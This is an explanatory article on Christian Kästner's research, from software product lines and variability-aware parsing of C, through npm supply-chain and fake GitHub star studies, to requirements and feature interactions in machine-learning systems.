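# Christian Kästner: from software variability research to machine-learning engineering

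## Doctoral research in Magdeburg on programs with many variants (to 2010)

Christian Kästner is a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He earned his doctorate at the University of Magdeburg in 2010 for research on programs with many variants, and later began studying software products with machine-learning components.

Many programs ship in more than one version. A database maker may need a small version for a device with little memory and a large one for a server, and writing each from scratch would duplicate most of the work. A software product line is a set of related programs that developers generate from one common code base. The programs differ in their features, which are units of functionality that a program can include or leave out, such as support for transactions in a database. Each choice of features yields one variant, and variability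 is a code base's ability to yield different variants. The Linux kernel is a familiar example of such a code base and had more than 5,000 features around 2010.

Practitioners commonly build such product lines with a preprocessor, a tool that includes or removes marked pieces of source code before compilation. In C, a programmer writes a line such as `#ifdef TRANSACTIONS` above a piece of code and `#endif` below it. If the person building the program has not selected the `TRANSACTIONS` feature, the preprocessor deletes everything between the two lines. Each piece of code therefore has a presence condition, a logical formula over features that determines which variants contain the code. Code inside nested markings for features A and B has the presence condition A ∧ B ("A and B").

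A program with n independent optional features has 2^n variants, so ten features give 1,024 and 33 give about 8.6 billion. Kästner remarked in his dissertation, *Virtual Separation of Concerns* (2010), that 33 features are enough for every person on the planet to have a different variant. In practice features depend on one another, and developers can record the permitted combinations in a feature model. The dissertation's example is a toy database with nine features, four of them compulsory. The other five would allow 32 combinations, but only ten are valid, because a variant needs exactly one operating system and at least one storage structure, and transactions work with only one of the two structures. Real product lines still have millions or billions of valid variants, too many to compile. Hewlett-Packard's printer firmware had over 2,000 features, but the company compiled and tested fewer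 than 100 variants, the ones its current printers needed. An error in any other combination could stay hidden until someone asked for that combination.

### Splitting Berkeley DB

Kästner's dissertation grew out of a disappointment with his master's thesis work. For that thesis he visited Don Batory's group at the University of Texas at Austin and began dividing the Java edition of Berkeley DB, Oracle's open-source database engine, into separate features. He used AspectJ, an extension of Java in which a programmer writes a feature as a separate module, with instructions for where a special compiler should insert it into the rest of the program. Within a month he had extracted 38 features by hand, which made up about a tenth of the code.

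About three quarters of the 1,144 changes this required were easy, since they added whole classes, methods or fields, or wrapped new behaviour around an existing method. Most of the rest fell inside methods, between two statements or in the middle of an expression, where AspectJ often had no way to attach the code. Kästner had to split methods up or add empty ones as hooks. Parameters were harder, because no language of this kind could add one to an existing method. He worked around this for all 59 methods to which the transactions feature adds a parameter, then left the locking feature alone because it changes 289 methods.

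He and two colleagues treated this as a general problem in a 2008 paper, *Granularity in Software Product Lines*. A separate module can add code only where order does not matter. A new method can go anywhere in a class, but a new statement has to go at one exact point, which may shift when another feature also adds statements.

The code also contained 53 dependencies between features, although in principle there were only 16 constraints among them. For instance, any variant should have been able to collect statistics, but the statistics code referred to the transactions code and, directly or indirectly, to that of 14 other features. These dependencies cut the number of variants Kästner could generate from 3.6 billion to about 300,000, which differed mostly in small debugging, caching and input/output options. A known remedy was to move code shared by two features into an extra module and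 include it only when both were selected. He tried this only on the statistics feature, where it took nine extra modules and over 200 further changes.

Kästner conceded that Berkeley DB was a hard test, since its developers had not planned for this kind of division, many of the features were very small, and databases are complex programs. But he argued that the problems with fine-grained changes and shared code were conceptual, so they would recur even with a better module language.

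Kästner found an alternative while marking features on printouts of the code with coloured pens to find his way around it. He realised that he could treat the colours as instructions and build a variant without the red feature by deleting everything red. Batory encouraged the idea, although it led away from the work both of them had done until then. The idea became CIDE, a prototype plug-in for the Eclipse programming environment and the test bed for Kästner's dissertation.

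### Modules or markings

Kästner wrote the dissertation in Gunter Saake's group in Magdeburg and defended it on 31 May 2010. The referees were Saake, Batory and Krzysztof Czarnecki. Kästner's closest collaborator was Sven Apel, whose Magdeburg dissertation, *The Role of Features and Aspects in Software Development* (2006), also had Saake and Batory among its referees. Apel was in Passau by 2009, and the two worked together mostly by email and telephone. They were still publishing joint articles in 2022.

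Apel and Kästner often took opposite approaches to the same problem. Apel favoured composition, in which each feature has its own module and a tool assembles the selected modules into a variant. Kästner favoured annotation, in which all features share one body of code and a tool removes the marked pieces that a variant does not need. Most academics agreed with Apel. A much-cited 1992 paper had "#ifdef considered harmful" in its title, and many researchers advised programmers to limit or abandon preprocessors.

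Kästner and Apel (2009), in an article also titled *Virtual Separation of Concerns*, set out four standard complaints about preprocessors. The code of one feature is scattered through the whole program, so a programmer who wants to understand or remove the feature must search everywhere. The markings clutter the code, and in one example a nine-line method grows to 21 lines once a single feature is marked. Scattered code is hard to reuse in another project. Preprocessors also make errors easy to introduce, because a tool like C's treats a program as plain text and will delete a closing bracket while leaving the opening one.

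They responded by proposing to keep the markings and improve the tools. With "virtual separation of concerns", a feature's code stays where it is, and software gives the programmer many of the benefits of a separate module. They offered no new tool for reuse, only the rule of thumb that programmers should put the core of a feature into ordinary modules and scatter only the calls to it, which would be of little use in another project anyway.

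Markings were also familiar to programmers, and the same mechanism worked on Java, C or a web page. For code shared by two features, programmers could nest one marking inside another instead of creating an extra module. Even so, Kästner and Apel did not judge either approach better and said they were pursuing both. They admitted that no view could let programmers compile one feature separately from the others.

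### Making marked code readable

CIDE offered views to counter scattering. A view on a feature shows only that feature's code and a little context, such as the name of the surrounding class. A view on a variant shows the code that a given selection of features would produce. Developers can edit both kinds of view, and small markers show where code is hidden so that the tool can put changes back in the right place. The dissertation contains no experiment on these views, though Kästner could point to an earlier study of a different editor, in which views on variants raised developers' productivity by 40%.

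To reduce clutter, CIDE replaced the `#ifdef` lines with a background colour for each feature. A program with hundreds of features might need hundreds of colours, so Kästner counted the features on each 50-line page of 40 open-source C programs, including Linux and the compiler gcc. Two thirds of the pages had no markings, and three colours were enough for 96% of pages. The worst pages had up to 41 different markings, and he accepted that programmers would have to go back to text for those.

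Janet Feigenspan tested the colours in a controlled experiment for her master's thesis, which was supervised as part of the doctoral project. The subjects were 43 students at Passau who had taken a course on product lines. They all worked on the same program, which managed photos and other media on mobile phones and had about 4,000 lines of code and four optional features. The features were marked with text for 21 students and with colours for the other 22.

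| Task | Text | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Find the classes each feature affects | 12 min | 7 min |
| Find code shared by several features | 6 min | 5 min |
| Fix the first three bugs | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Fix the fourth and hardest bug | 17 min | 23 min |

Colour made no significant difference to the number of correct answers. The slow result on the last bug surprised the researchers, who suspected that the bright red background filling the whole file was the cause. Nearly all the students who had worked with text still believed they would have done better with colours.

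The dissertation's introduction cites an improvement in program comprehension of up to 43%, which is the time saved on the first task, a search, where a visual cue should help most. The experiment does not show that colours help people repair programs, and the result for the last bug is evidence that they can hinder it. Kästner acknowledged that results from students reading a small program without a normal editor's help might not carry over to professionals or to programs with hundreds of features.

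### Ruling out broken variants

The stray bracket is a syntax error, meaning it violates the language's grammar. CIDE prevents such errors by allowing only disciplined annotations, which mark code that the grammar treats as optional. A programmer can mark a whole method or statement, since removing either leaves a grammatical program, but not a lone bracket or the name of a class. Because the rule comes from the grammar, Kästner could quickly extend it to other languages, and he generated 17 such extensions.

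To find out whether programmers would accept the restriction, Kästner measured how often they already followed it in the same 40 C programs, which together had over 30 million lines and about 359,000 markings. On average, 89% of a program's markings were already disciplined. A stricter count, which accepted only markings around whole statements and top-level elements such as functions, gave 87%. The share ranged from 77% in the text editor Vim to 100% in a small mathematics program with 30 markings, and was 95% in Linux.

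These figures suggest that the restriction is tolerable, but they come from a tool that could only approximate the structure of C code. They also describe what programmers do, not whether disciplined code is easier to maintain. Someone would still have to rewrite more than 40,000 markings, which Kästner expected to take moderate effort. His closest evidence came from three Java programs for mobile phones, where only 11 of some 1,300 markings were undisciplined, and all 11 were easy to fix.

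A variant can be grammatical and still fail to compile, for instance when it calls a method that the preprocessor has removed. Finding such type errors across a whole product line is the most technical part of the dissertation. A slightly altered version of its database example shows how the check works:

```
class Database {
  #ifdef TRANSACTIONS
  void commit(Object k, Object d) { storage.set(k, d); }
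  #endif
}
class Storage {
  #ifdef WRITE
  void set(Object k, Object d) { ... }
  #endif
}
```

The call to `set` has the presence condition TRANSACTIONS, and the method `set` has the presence condition WRITE. A variant compiles if it has both features, neither, or only WRITE, in which case the method exists but is never called. A variant with only TRANSACTIONS does not compile, because it calls a method that doesn't exist.

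The requirement is that wherever the call exists, the method exists too. Write FM for the feature model as a logical formula and PC for a presence condition. Then the following must hold for every selection of features:

FM ⇒ (PC(call) ⇒ PC(method))

To test this without listing the variants, the checker looks for a counterexample, a selection that satisfies FM ∧ PC(call) ∧ ¬PC(method). It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values makes a formula true. Kästner took this technique from earlier work by Thaker and colleagues. If the feature model doesn't constrain the two features, the solver finds a selection that includes TRANSACTIONS but not WRITE, and the checker reports an error. If the developers then add the rule that TRANSACTIONS requires WRITE, because a read-only database has no use for transactions, no selection satisfies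 the formula and the same code passes.

The full type system makes comparable checks for fields, parameters, superclasses and so on. Kästner's first implementation for Java missed some of them and let broken variants through, so he turned to formal proof. He defined Colored Featherweight Java, a language for product lines based on a very small subset of Java that researchers use for such proofs. The main theorem is that if a product line passes the check, every variant generated from a valid selection of features is well typed. Thomas Thüm, then a student on the project, proved this in Coq, a system in which a computer verifies each step.

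The type system rejects some product lines whose variants would all be well-typed. Kästner accepted this to stay compatible with existing Java tools. The theorem covers only the small language, not all of Java, and he called his implementation for full Java "certainly not complete". A well-typed variant can also still misbehave. For example, if one feature contains the only instruction that releases a lock, a variant without that feature compiles and then hangs.

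The method was fast enough for everyday use on real programs. Compiling one variant of Berkeley DB took 2.6 seconds, and checking the whole product line took 21 seconds. Compiling all 3.6 billion variants one after another would have taken almost 300 years. Kästner also ran the checker on three published mobile phone programs whose developers had used ordinary preprocessor markings. It found inconsistencies in each, all minor and easy to fix. In the media program from the colour experiment, for example, a variant with text messaging but no photo feature did not compile, because the messaging feature existed only to send photos and nobody had recorded this dependency.

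All of these test programs were written in Java, but most preprocessor code is in C. The C preprocessor also inserts other files and expands abbreviations called macros, which makes the structure of the code very hard to recover before the preprocessor has run. After it has run, only one variant is left. CIDE therefore recognised C functions and statements by their typical shape, which gave a weaker guarantee. When Kästner submitted his dissertation, he was already building a type checker for C with an industrial partner, and he continued working on the problem in Marburg with a tool called TypeChef.

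## Marburg and Carnegie Mellon: checking all configurations at once (from 2010)

After his doctorate, Kästner went to the University of Marburg, where he worked with Klaus Ostermann, a programming languages researcher. He was still publishing from Marburg in October 2011. By October 2012 he had moved to Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Software Research. *Variability-Aware Interpretation* (Pusch, 2012), a Marburg bachelor thesis he co-advised, lists him with that affiliation. At both universities he worked on how to check every variant of a C program, the problem his dissertation had left open.

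### Reading C without choosing a variant

After the preprocessor has run on a C program, a lexer splits the text into tokens, such as numbers, names and brackets, and a parser arranges the tokens in a syntax tree that shows which belong together. Type checkers and most other tools work on this tree, which normally represents only one variant of the program.

Kästner, Giarrusso and colleagues (2011) built one syntax tree for all variants of a program in *Variability-Aware Parsing in the Presence of Lexical Macros and Conditional Compilation*. Some earlier tools parsed the variants one by one, which takes up to a million runs for a file with 20 features. Others accepted only tidy uses of the preprocessor or relied on guesses, for example that any name in capital letters is a macro. The Marburg group wanted its tool, TypeChef, to parse existing code unchanged and get every variant right. Their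 test of correctness was that cutting the common tree down to one variant must give the same result as generating that variant first and parsing it normally.

TypeChef's lexer includes the other files and expands the macros, but it keeps all the alternatives. Take this fragment:

```
#ifdef A
#define X 4
#else
#define X 5
#endif
2 * 3 + X
```

The lexer turns it into the six tokens `2`, `*`, `3`, `+`, `4` and `5`. Each token has a presence condition. The first four belong to every variant, `4` has the condition A, and `5` has the condition ¬A ("not A").

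The parser then reads the tokens from left to right. It keeps a formula, its context, that describes the variants it is currently parsing. At each token a SAT solver compares the context with the token's presence condition, and there are three possible outcomes:

1. If the context implies the condition, all of these variants contain the token, and the parser reads it.
2. If the context contradicts the condition, none of them contains the token, and the parser skips it.
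3. Otherwise the parser splits in two. One branch adds the condition to its context and the other adds the condition's negation.

In the example, the parser starts with all variants and reads `2 * 3 +` once. At `4` it splits. The branch for A reads `4` and skips `5`, while the branch for ¬A does the reverse. Two branches can join when both have succeeded and would read the same token next. These two now meet that condition, so the parser adds a choice node to the tree, meaning "4 if A, otherwise 5", and continues as a single parser.

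Undisciplined markings take more work to parse. Suppose that in `3 * (2 + 4)` only the two brackets depend on feature A. The result is 18 with A and 10 without it, and the two trees have different shapes, so the parser must read `2 + 4` twice, once for each tree. In the worst case this duplication grows exponentially with the number of features, and no correct parser can avoid that, since every variant could in principle be a completely different program. Kästner and his co-authors assumed that programmers seldom write such code, and that where they do, the duplication stays local.

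TypeChef needed a special way to parse long lists. A C file is essentially a list of declarations, many of them optional. If the first is optional, the parser branch that skips it reads the second declaration while the other branch is still reading the first. The branches can then stay one declaration apart until the end of the file, so everything is parsed twice. TypeChef therefore first tries to parse an optional entry by itself and attach its presence condition, without splitting into branches.

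### The Linux kernel

The group tried the parser on the Linux kernel for x86 processors, the type in most personal computers. This version had 7,665 C files and 6,065 features that a user could switch on or off. Included files and expanded macros brought the input to 2.6 billion tokens. A typical file depended on 207 features, which ruled out parsing its variants one at a time.

TypeChef parsed all of it in about 85 hours on one machine, while compiling a single variant with ordinary tools took 15 to 20 minutes. As hoped, the damage stayed local enough that rereading tokens added only 4.1% to the work. Because the files can be parsed independently, a few computers could finish overnight.

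The researchers found no syntax errors in any x86 variant that a user could build. Many files produced error messages at first, but these came from combinations of options that Linux forbids. In one case, switching off support for multiple processors defined a macro with the same name as a function, which made the function's first line invalid. The build system never compiles that file without multiprocessor support, so the error could not occur. The researchers added 54 such dependencies by hand. They thought the result was plausible for a released and carefully reviewed kernel, and expected to find more type errors than syntax errors.

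The coverage of "all variants" also had limits here. The group fixed 30 features with numeric or text values at their defaults, left out 28 files that depended on generated code, and had to use partly heuristic tools to work out which files the build system would compile. The experiment found few bugs, but it shows that the method scales to one of the largest C programs.

Kästner and colleagues were also more critical of preprocessors than Kästner had been in 2009, when he and Apel proposed keeping the markings and improving the tools. They wrote that something better should have replaced preprocessors decades ago, and that TypeChef was for programmers who were stuck with them.

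### A faster rival

Within a year, Gazzillo and Grimm at New York University published a competing parser, *SuperC* (June 2012). It followed the same general approach as TypeChef, keeping the alternatives and splitting and joining branches. But Gazzillo and Grimm objected that TypeChef's lexer missed several ways in which preprocessor instructions can interact, and that its parser made developers rewrite a language's grammar using TypeChef's own building blocks and choose the right places to join. SuperC could reuse existing grammars and joined branches automatically.

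They ran both tools on the same 7,665 Linux files:

| | SuperC | TypeChef |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 12.5 hours | 52.9 hours |
| Slowest file | 10 seconds | over 15 minutes |
| Extra macro definitions needed for Linux | 4 | those 4 and over 300 more |

SuperC was three to four times faster than TypeChef on most files. Gazzillo and Grimm were more concerned about TypeChef's long delays on a few files. They suspected the SAT solver, which needs each formula in a standard form that can take a lot of computation to produce. SuperC avoided this step by storing its formulas as binary decision diagrams, a compact graph representation. TypeChef also ran only on a restricted setup of this one kernel version, while SuperC handled the unrestricted kernel and a newer release.

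SuperC's own developers ran the comparison, but the gap is too wide for tuning to explain, and SuperC was the better tool on parsing alone. TypeChef's developers later included SuperC's code in their project as an experimental alternative lexer.

Kästner had always meant the parser as a first step. *Large-Scale Variability-Aware Type Checking and Dataflow Analysis* (2012), a report by Liebig, von Rhein, Kästner, Apel and others at Passau, extended the approach to type errors and to data-flow analysis, which traces how values move through a program. The type checker walks over the common tree much as an ordinary one would, but it reports the configurations in which each error occurs. For example, a call may be wrong only if A is selected and B is not. In *Parsing Unpreprocessed C Code* (2015), a talk at the SPLASH programming conference, Kästner described a type system for all compile-time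 configurations of Linux and a tool for restructuring C code without breaking any variant.

With Ostermann and Sebastian Erdweg, he also returned to a weakness he had admitted in 2009, that programmers could not compile marked features separately. *A Variability-Aware Module System* (2012) allowed variability inside a module and in its interface, so a tool could check all variants of each module without access to the rest of the program.

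### Running a test in every variant

Developers find variants that compile but misbehave by running tests, normally in one variant at a time. From 2012 Kästner worked on variability-aware execution, which runs a test once for all variants.

The interpreter works much like the parser. Suppose a blog shows the first 55 words of each post, and an optional plugin shortens this to 20. The interpreter stores the value as "20 if the plugin is on, otherwise 55" instead of starting two runs. Instructions that don't use this value run once. Those that do run once for each alternative, and then the interpreter returns to a single shared execution. With 50 plugins that don't read or change one another's data, the extra work is closer to 50 short extra executions than to 2^50 complete runs. When a test fails, the interpreter can give a formula for all the combinations in which it fails.

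Nguyen, Kästner and Nguyen (2014) tried this on WordPress, the widely used blogging software, in *Exploring variability-aware execution for testing plugin-based web applications*. WordPress plugins come from many developers who may not know of one another, and no one tests all the plugins together. Fifty plugins allow 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The researchers' interpreter covered them in under seven minutes and found two plugin conflicts, one of them previously unreported.

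These conflicts are feature interactions, meaning behaviour that appears only when certain features are combined. The check found just two among a quadrillion combinations, and its speed was possible only because most plugins barely affected one another during the tests. It covered only what the tests exercised, so it would have missed a conflict on a page that no test opened.

The method is slow because the interpreter must track conditions on every value. Wong, Meinicke and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Variational Execution with Transparent Bytecode Transformation*, a paper Kästner co-wrote, reported that the leading Java interpreter of this kind takes 100 to 800 times as long as a single run. Even at 800 times, it is faster than running every variant once there are ten independent options, which give 1,024 variants, but it is slower than testing only twenty of them. Wong and colleagues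 proposed rewriting the compiled program so that it does the tracking itself on an ordinary Java system, which also spares researchers the laborious task of modifying an interpreter.

Kästner and others later used the method to find which combinations of changes made in parallel by several programmers break a test, treating each change as if it were an optional feature. In continuing work on such analyses elsewhere, Vieira, Alves and Teixeira (2025) both shared work across variants and reused results from earlier versions of the same program.

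### Is a sample enough?

Most developers take the much simpler approach of testing a handful of variants. They might switch on as many features as possible, or choose a set of variants in which every pair of features appears both together and apart. This works with any compiler and any test suite, whereas tools like TypeChef take years to build and have to be adapted to each language. But it misses some code. Gazzillo and Grimm cited a finding that the standard "everything on" configuration of Linux includes less than 80% of its optional blocks of code, mainly because some blocks are alternatives to others.

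*Scalable Analysis of Variable Software* (Liebig, von Rhein and colleagues, 2013) compared the two approaches. Many of the same researchers followed it with a larger study, *Variability-Aware Static Analysis at Scale* (von Rhein, Liebig and colleagues, 2018), which ran seven analyses on five C programs: Linux, the toolkit BusyBox, the encryption library OpenSSL, the database SQLite and the C library uClibc. Checking all variants together was faster than most of the sampling methods and found more potential bugs. In OpenSSL, this took less time than checking two variants separately.

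Kästner also co-wrote the strongest argument for sampling. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) measured how many known faults in open-source C programs each algorithm would have caught. Larger samples caught more faults, but very simple methods gave the best return for the effort in most situations. One of these methods tests just two configurations, one with nearly all features on and one with nearly all features off. Some of the more elaborate algorithms became impractical when the researchers dropped simplifying assumptions, such as the assumption that a tool can ignore constraints between features.

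The two results are compatible. The 2018 study concerned static analysis, which inspects code without running it, and tools that could check all configurations at once this way already existed for C. A team that lacks such a tool, or needs to run its program on real hardware, still has to sample configurations. The 2016 study counted only known faults, so it may overrate methods that sample the configurations people usually check.

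Brute force is sometimes feasible. In *Sampling & Testing all configurations*, a master's thesis at Namur in Belgium, Halin and Nuttinck tested each of the more than 26,000 configurations of JHipster, a popular, industrial-strength program that generates web applications. About a third of them failed, so untested combinations are evidently a problem even in programs much smaller than Linux.

Kästner explained this work to newcomers in two 2013 publications. *Feature-Oriented Software Development* (Kästner and Apel, 2013) is a tutorial that runs from feature models to variability-aware type checking. The textbook *Feature-Oriented Software Product Lines*, by Apel, Batory, Kästner and Saake, covers the field at greater length and brought together supporters of modules and supporters of markings.

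### Predicting speed

Features also affect how fast a program runs, which a yes-or-no check can't measure. A user choosing among thousands of settings wants to know which combination will be fast enough, but there are too many combinations to measure them all. Kästner worked on this problem with Apel and Norbert Siegmund, who had also been in Saake's group in Magdeburg.

Their approach was to measure a small number of variants and fit a formula that predicts the rest. As an invented example, suppose a backup program takes 10 seconds, encryption adds 4 and compression adds 5. With both switched on it takes 15 seconds instead of the expected 19, because compressed files leave less to encrypt. If E and C are 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off, the model is:

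time = 10 + 4E + 5C − 4EC

The last term is the feature interaction. Without it, the prediction for the combined case would be off by 4 seconds. With many features, there are far too many possible interactions to measure, so the difficulty is finding the few that matter.

Siegmund, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Performance via Automated Feature-Interaction Detection*, used three rules of thumb to decide which combinations to measure. Their predictions were 95% accurate on average across six real programs, including databases and web servers. Siegmund, Grebhahn and colleagues (2015), in *Performance-Influence Models for Highly Configurable Systems*, used machine learning to select the terms of the formula and added numeric settings such as cache size. They kept the formula readable so that a developer could see which option or combination was slowing the program down.

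The researchers used machine learning only as a tool. The programs they studied were conventional, and they could check a prediction by running the variant and timing it.

### Packages that depend on one another

At Carnegie Mellon, Kästner began a second line of research on open-source software with his colleagues James Herbsleb and Bogdan Vasilescu. A modern program may use hundreds of packages that strangers write and update on their own schedules. As with WordPress plugins, no single developer controls the combination. Kästner now studied the people as well as the code, using interviews and large collections of project data.

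In *How to Break an API* (2016), Bogart, Kästner, Herbsleb and colleagues compared how three communities handled changes that would break other people's programs. (An API is the set of functions a package offers to other programs.) Developers of Eclipse, the programming environment, went to great lengths to avoid breaking anything, even if that meant keeping old mistakes. In CRAN, the package collection for the statistics language R, developers could make breaking changes but were expected to warn and help the maintainers of affected packages. In npm, the collection for JavaScript, developers could make breaking changes freely as long as they signalled them in the version number, and users decided when to upgrade.

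In Eclipse, the developer of the package handles the work a change creates. In npm, more of that work falls to the users, and in CRAN both are expected to coordinate. Bogart and his co-authors traced these differences to what each community values, such as stability in Eclipse and ease of publishing in npm. Tools and rules that suit one community may therefore fail in another.

Automatic upgrades are also a security risk. If attackers take over a popular package and publish a malicious version, every project that upgrades automatically may install it. Security experts often recommend pinning, which means naming one exact version of a package instead of a range. Hao He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested this advice in *Pinning Is Futile* by simulating which versions npm would have installed on various past dates under different policies.

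As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. Surprisingly, pinning only the direct dependencies, the packages a project itself names, could increase its exposure to malicious updates when the network of dependencies was large. Those packages have dependencies of their own, which can still change, and the way npm selects versions can increase the exposure further. The finding comes from simulations of npm, so it does not show that pinning has this effect everywhere. It does weaken the case for projects using pinning as a defence on their own, and the paper explored ways for the maintainers of many packages to pin together. Kästner also contributed that year to *Research Directions in Software Supply Chain Security*, and to reports on two 2024 summits, one with industry and one with government.

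Developers also have to decide which packages to trust, and many look at a project's stars on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Anyone with an account can give a star, and some sellers offer them in bulk. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2026), Hao He, Yang and colleagues, including Vasilescu and Kästner, searched the site's activity from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time.

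They found some six million suspicious stars, with a sharp rise in 2024. Most of these stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malware, often disguised as pirated software or game cheats. Buying stars seemed to be a poor investment for the other projects, because the bought stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability. The stars are only "suspected" fakes, as the title says, because the method infers fraud from behaviour and cannot prove that anyone paid for a particular star.

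## The turn to software with machine-learning components (from about 2019)

In the autumn of 2019, Kästner and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Eunsuk Kang taught a new course, Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems, to 12 graduate students. Kästner had earlier used machine learning to predict the speed of conventional programs, but this course dealt with programs that contain machine learning. An ML-enabled system is a software product with at least one machine-learned model, a function that an algorithm derives from example data rather than one a programmer writes. The model can be a small extra, such as a feature that predicts audits in a tax program, or nearly the whole product.

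In *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems*, Kästner and Kang (2020) explained why they had created a course on the subject. Their students were increasingly interested in AI, but most AI courses taught them to get the most accurate model out of a fixed dataset. Someone who runs a product also has to update the model, pay for the computing, notice when predictions get worse, and decide what should happen when one is wrong. Kästner and Kang thought software engineers could help because they had decades of practice building reliable systems from unreliable parts.

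They also argued that AI-enabled systems have few unique problems. In their view, adding a model makes a project more like complex ordinary software, where developers can no longer get away with poor practices. They offered this as a postulate, without data.

The course was for students who knew some machine learning and had some experience of software engineering. For the assignments, the teachers built a simulated film-streaming service with 160,000 users, whose tastes came from a real collection of film ratings. Student teams saw only a stream of events, such as who had watched or rated which film, and had to answer requests for recommendations. The simulated users reacted to the recommendations, so a team that kept recommending horror films would create more horror fans, and its next batch of data would reflect that.

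Each team began by training a model and comparing several techniques on qualities other than accuracy. It then had to turn its experimental code into a dependable service, replace the model without interrupting that service, and test different versions on different users. In the last group assignment, the team looked for feedback loops and possible attacks. Individual exercises included analysing a self-driving car accident and measuring fairness in credit data.

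After the first run, Kästner and Kang reported that students often had gaps in one of the two subjects, which meant much of the material needed repeating. They recommended separate classes for the two backgrounds. The simulator produced only about 70 events and one recommendation request per second, so students had little reason to worry about operating costs. Tools for fairness and explainability were mostly experimental and hard to teach with. Kästner and Kang based these conclusions on their impressions of one small class and did not measure what the students had learned.

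By 2023 the course was called Machine Learning in Production. Its slides on *Gathering Requirements* introduced the requirements researcher Michael Jackson's distinction between the world and the machine. Developers always make assumptions about the world in which their software will run, and a system can fail because an assumption is wrong even though the code does what they intended.

### Models without specifications

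Kästner's central argument about machine learning concerns specifications, which state what a component must do so that people can judge its behaviour right or wrong. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses tax software as an example of a program with a specification. A computed tax return is either correct or wrong. A wrong result for even one valid input is a bug, and nobody would accept a program that was right for only 98% of users.

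A learned model usually has no such specification. Developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write down the rules for a task, so they collect examples and let an algorithm find a pattern. They expect some of the model's predictions to be wrong. An accuracy of 30% may be good for a hard problem, while 99% may be unimpressive for another. A wrong prediction is therefore not a bug in the ordinary sense, and developers have to ask whether the model fits the need well enough.

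Kästner put this idea into the title of a 2020 essay, *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering*. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a system should do. El-Soufi and Fleischmann spelled out the same analogy in a set of student slides, *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* (2020), treating the model as a specification. Software can carry out the model correctly and still give a wrong result because the model is the wrong one.

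An image-captioning system, which Kästner and colleagues took from a 2017 paper by Besmira Nushi and others, is a good test of the argument. The system passes a picture through three models:

1. A detector looks for 1,000 kinds of object and gives each a confidence score.
2. A language model writes 500 plausible sentences with the detected words, without seeing the picture.
3. A ranker compares the sentences with the picture and chooses one.

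The system captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture contained no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence. The language model then wrote the odd sentence but ranked it only 108th out of 500, and the ranker chose it anyway. In the tax program, a developer could find the faulty component by checking each component's output against its input. In the captioning system, all three models did somewhat badly, and a team with money to improve only one would struggle to choose.

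People can often recognise an individual mistake, such as a caption that mentions a non-existent blender, but they lack a rule that would settle every possible case. Human judges may also disagree about which of two reasonable captions is better. A team can still set partial requirements, such as insisting that captions be short or defining a fairness requirement formally. Kästner and his co-authors accepted this and placed both ordinary programs and learned models between the extremes of a full specification and none.

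### Models that interact

In a second picture, a teddy bear wore glasses and sat on a keyboard. The system's caption placed the bear on top of a computer, but there was no computer in the picture. Nushi and her co-authors corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and assigning full confidence to every object in the picture. The new caption was worse, because it added a person who wore the glasses and held the bear. Kästner and colleagues suspected that the language model assigned a higher probability to glasses on a person than on a teddy bear.

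When components have proper specifications, repairing one should never make the whole system less correct, although it may expose a bug elsewhere. But repairing a learned model can make the system less correct, because other models may have adapted to its usual mistakes. This matters more as the number of models grows. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo, for example, combined 18.

To Kästner, Kang and Apel, this looked like feature interaction, the problem Kästner had studied in WordPress plugins. They described one plugin that replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another that turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. The smiley plugin's developer could have prevented this only by knowing about the weather plugin. Physical systems are even harder, because an engineer would need to model the layout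 of the house, the ceiling fan and the open window to specify exactly how a smart heater affects room temperature.

Others saw a deeper break with the past. Giray's *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) reviewed 141 studies and concluded that the unpredictability of machine learning complicates every part of software engineering, and that no part had a mature set of tools. He quoted two industry writers, Lorica and Loukides, who expected machine learning to change software development "in fundamental ways". On this view, engineers without specifications have no basis for dividing work, testing parts separately or assigning blame.

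Kästner and his co-authors replied that software engineers have always worked with weak specifications. Most are informal documentation that leaves out side effects or resource use, and many are never written down. Engineers divide systems into parts anyway, because nobody can understand a large system all at once. They test the assembled whole, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and decide in advance how to settle conflicts. If several components of a self-driving car output different speeds, for example, the car can take the lowest. The ranker in the captioning system might learn such a rule by ranking sentences that mention people lower.

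This is a good answer to the problem of combining models, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Kästner and colleagues conceded that engineers can in principle write a specification for conventional software when they need one, if only to settle who is at fault, whereas they cannot write one for many learned models. The rule about speeds also depends on knowing that slower is safer, and captions have no equally obvious safe choice. Machine-learning developers also don't always have to divide a problem among several models. Some entries in the captioning competition used a single model, as do some experimental self-driving systems.

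Researchers have kept trying to write better requirements for models. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, by Heyn, Mao and colleagues, describes specifying the data as a continuing challenge and proposes using cause-and-effect diagrams to bring experts' knowledge into the design.

### What practitioners reported

Kästner's group also investigated how teams manage without clear specifications. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nadia Nahar, Shurui Zhou, Grace Lewis and Kästner interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations for 30 to 60 minutes each. About half of the participants worked mainly on machine learning, and most of the organisations were outside big tech. They presented the study at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2022.

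The researchers found that data scientists, who build the models, and software engineers often had trouble agreeing on requirements, obtaining training data, and fitting the model into the product.

Thirteen organisations built the model first and the product around it later. Their data scientists often received some data and a vague goal, and could neglect everything except accuracy. One team's customers liked the predictions but not the look and feel of the product. Another 13 organisations started with the product and then asked for a model, which could lead to impossible promises. One project manager wanted to claim that the system would produce no false positives. The other two developed both in parallel and reported fewer problems, though two is a very small sample.

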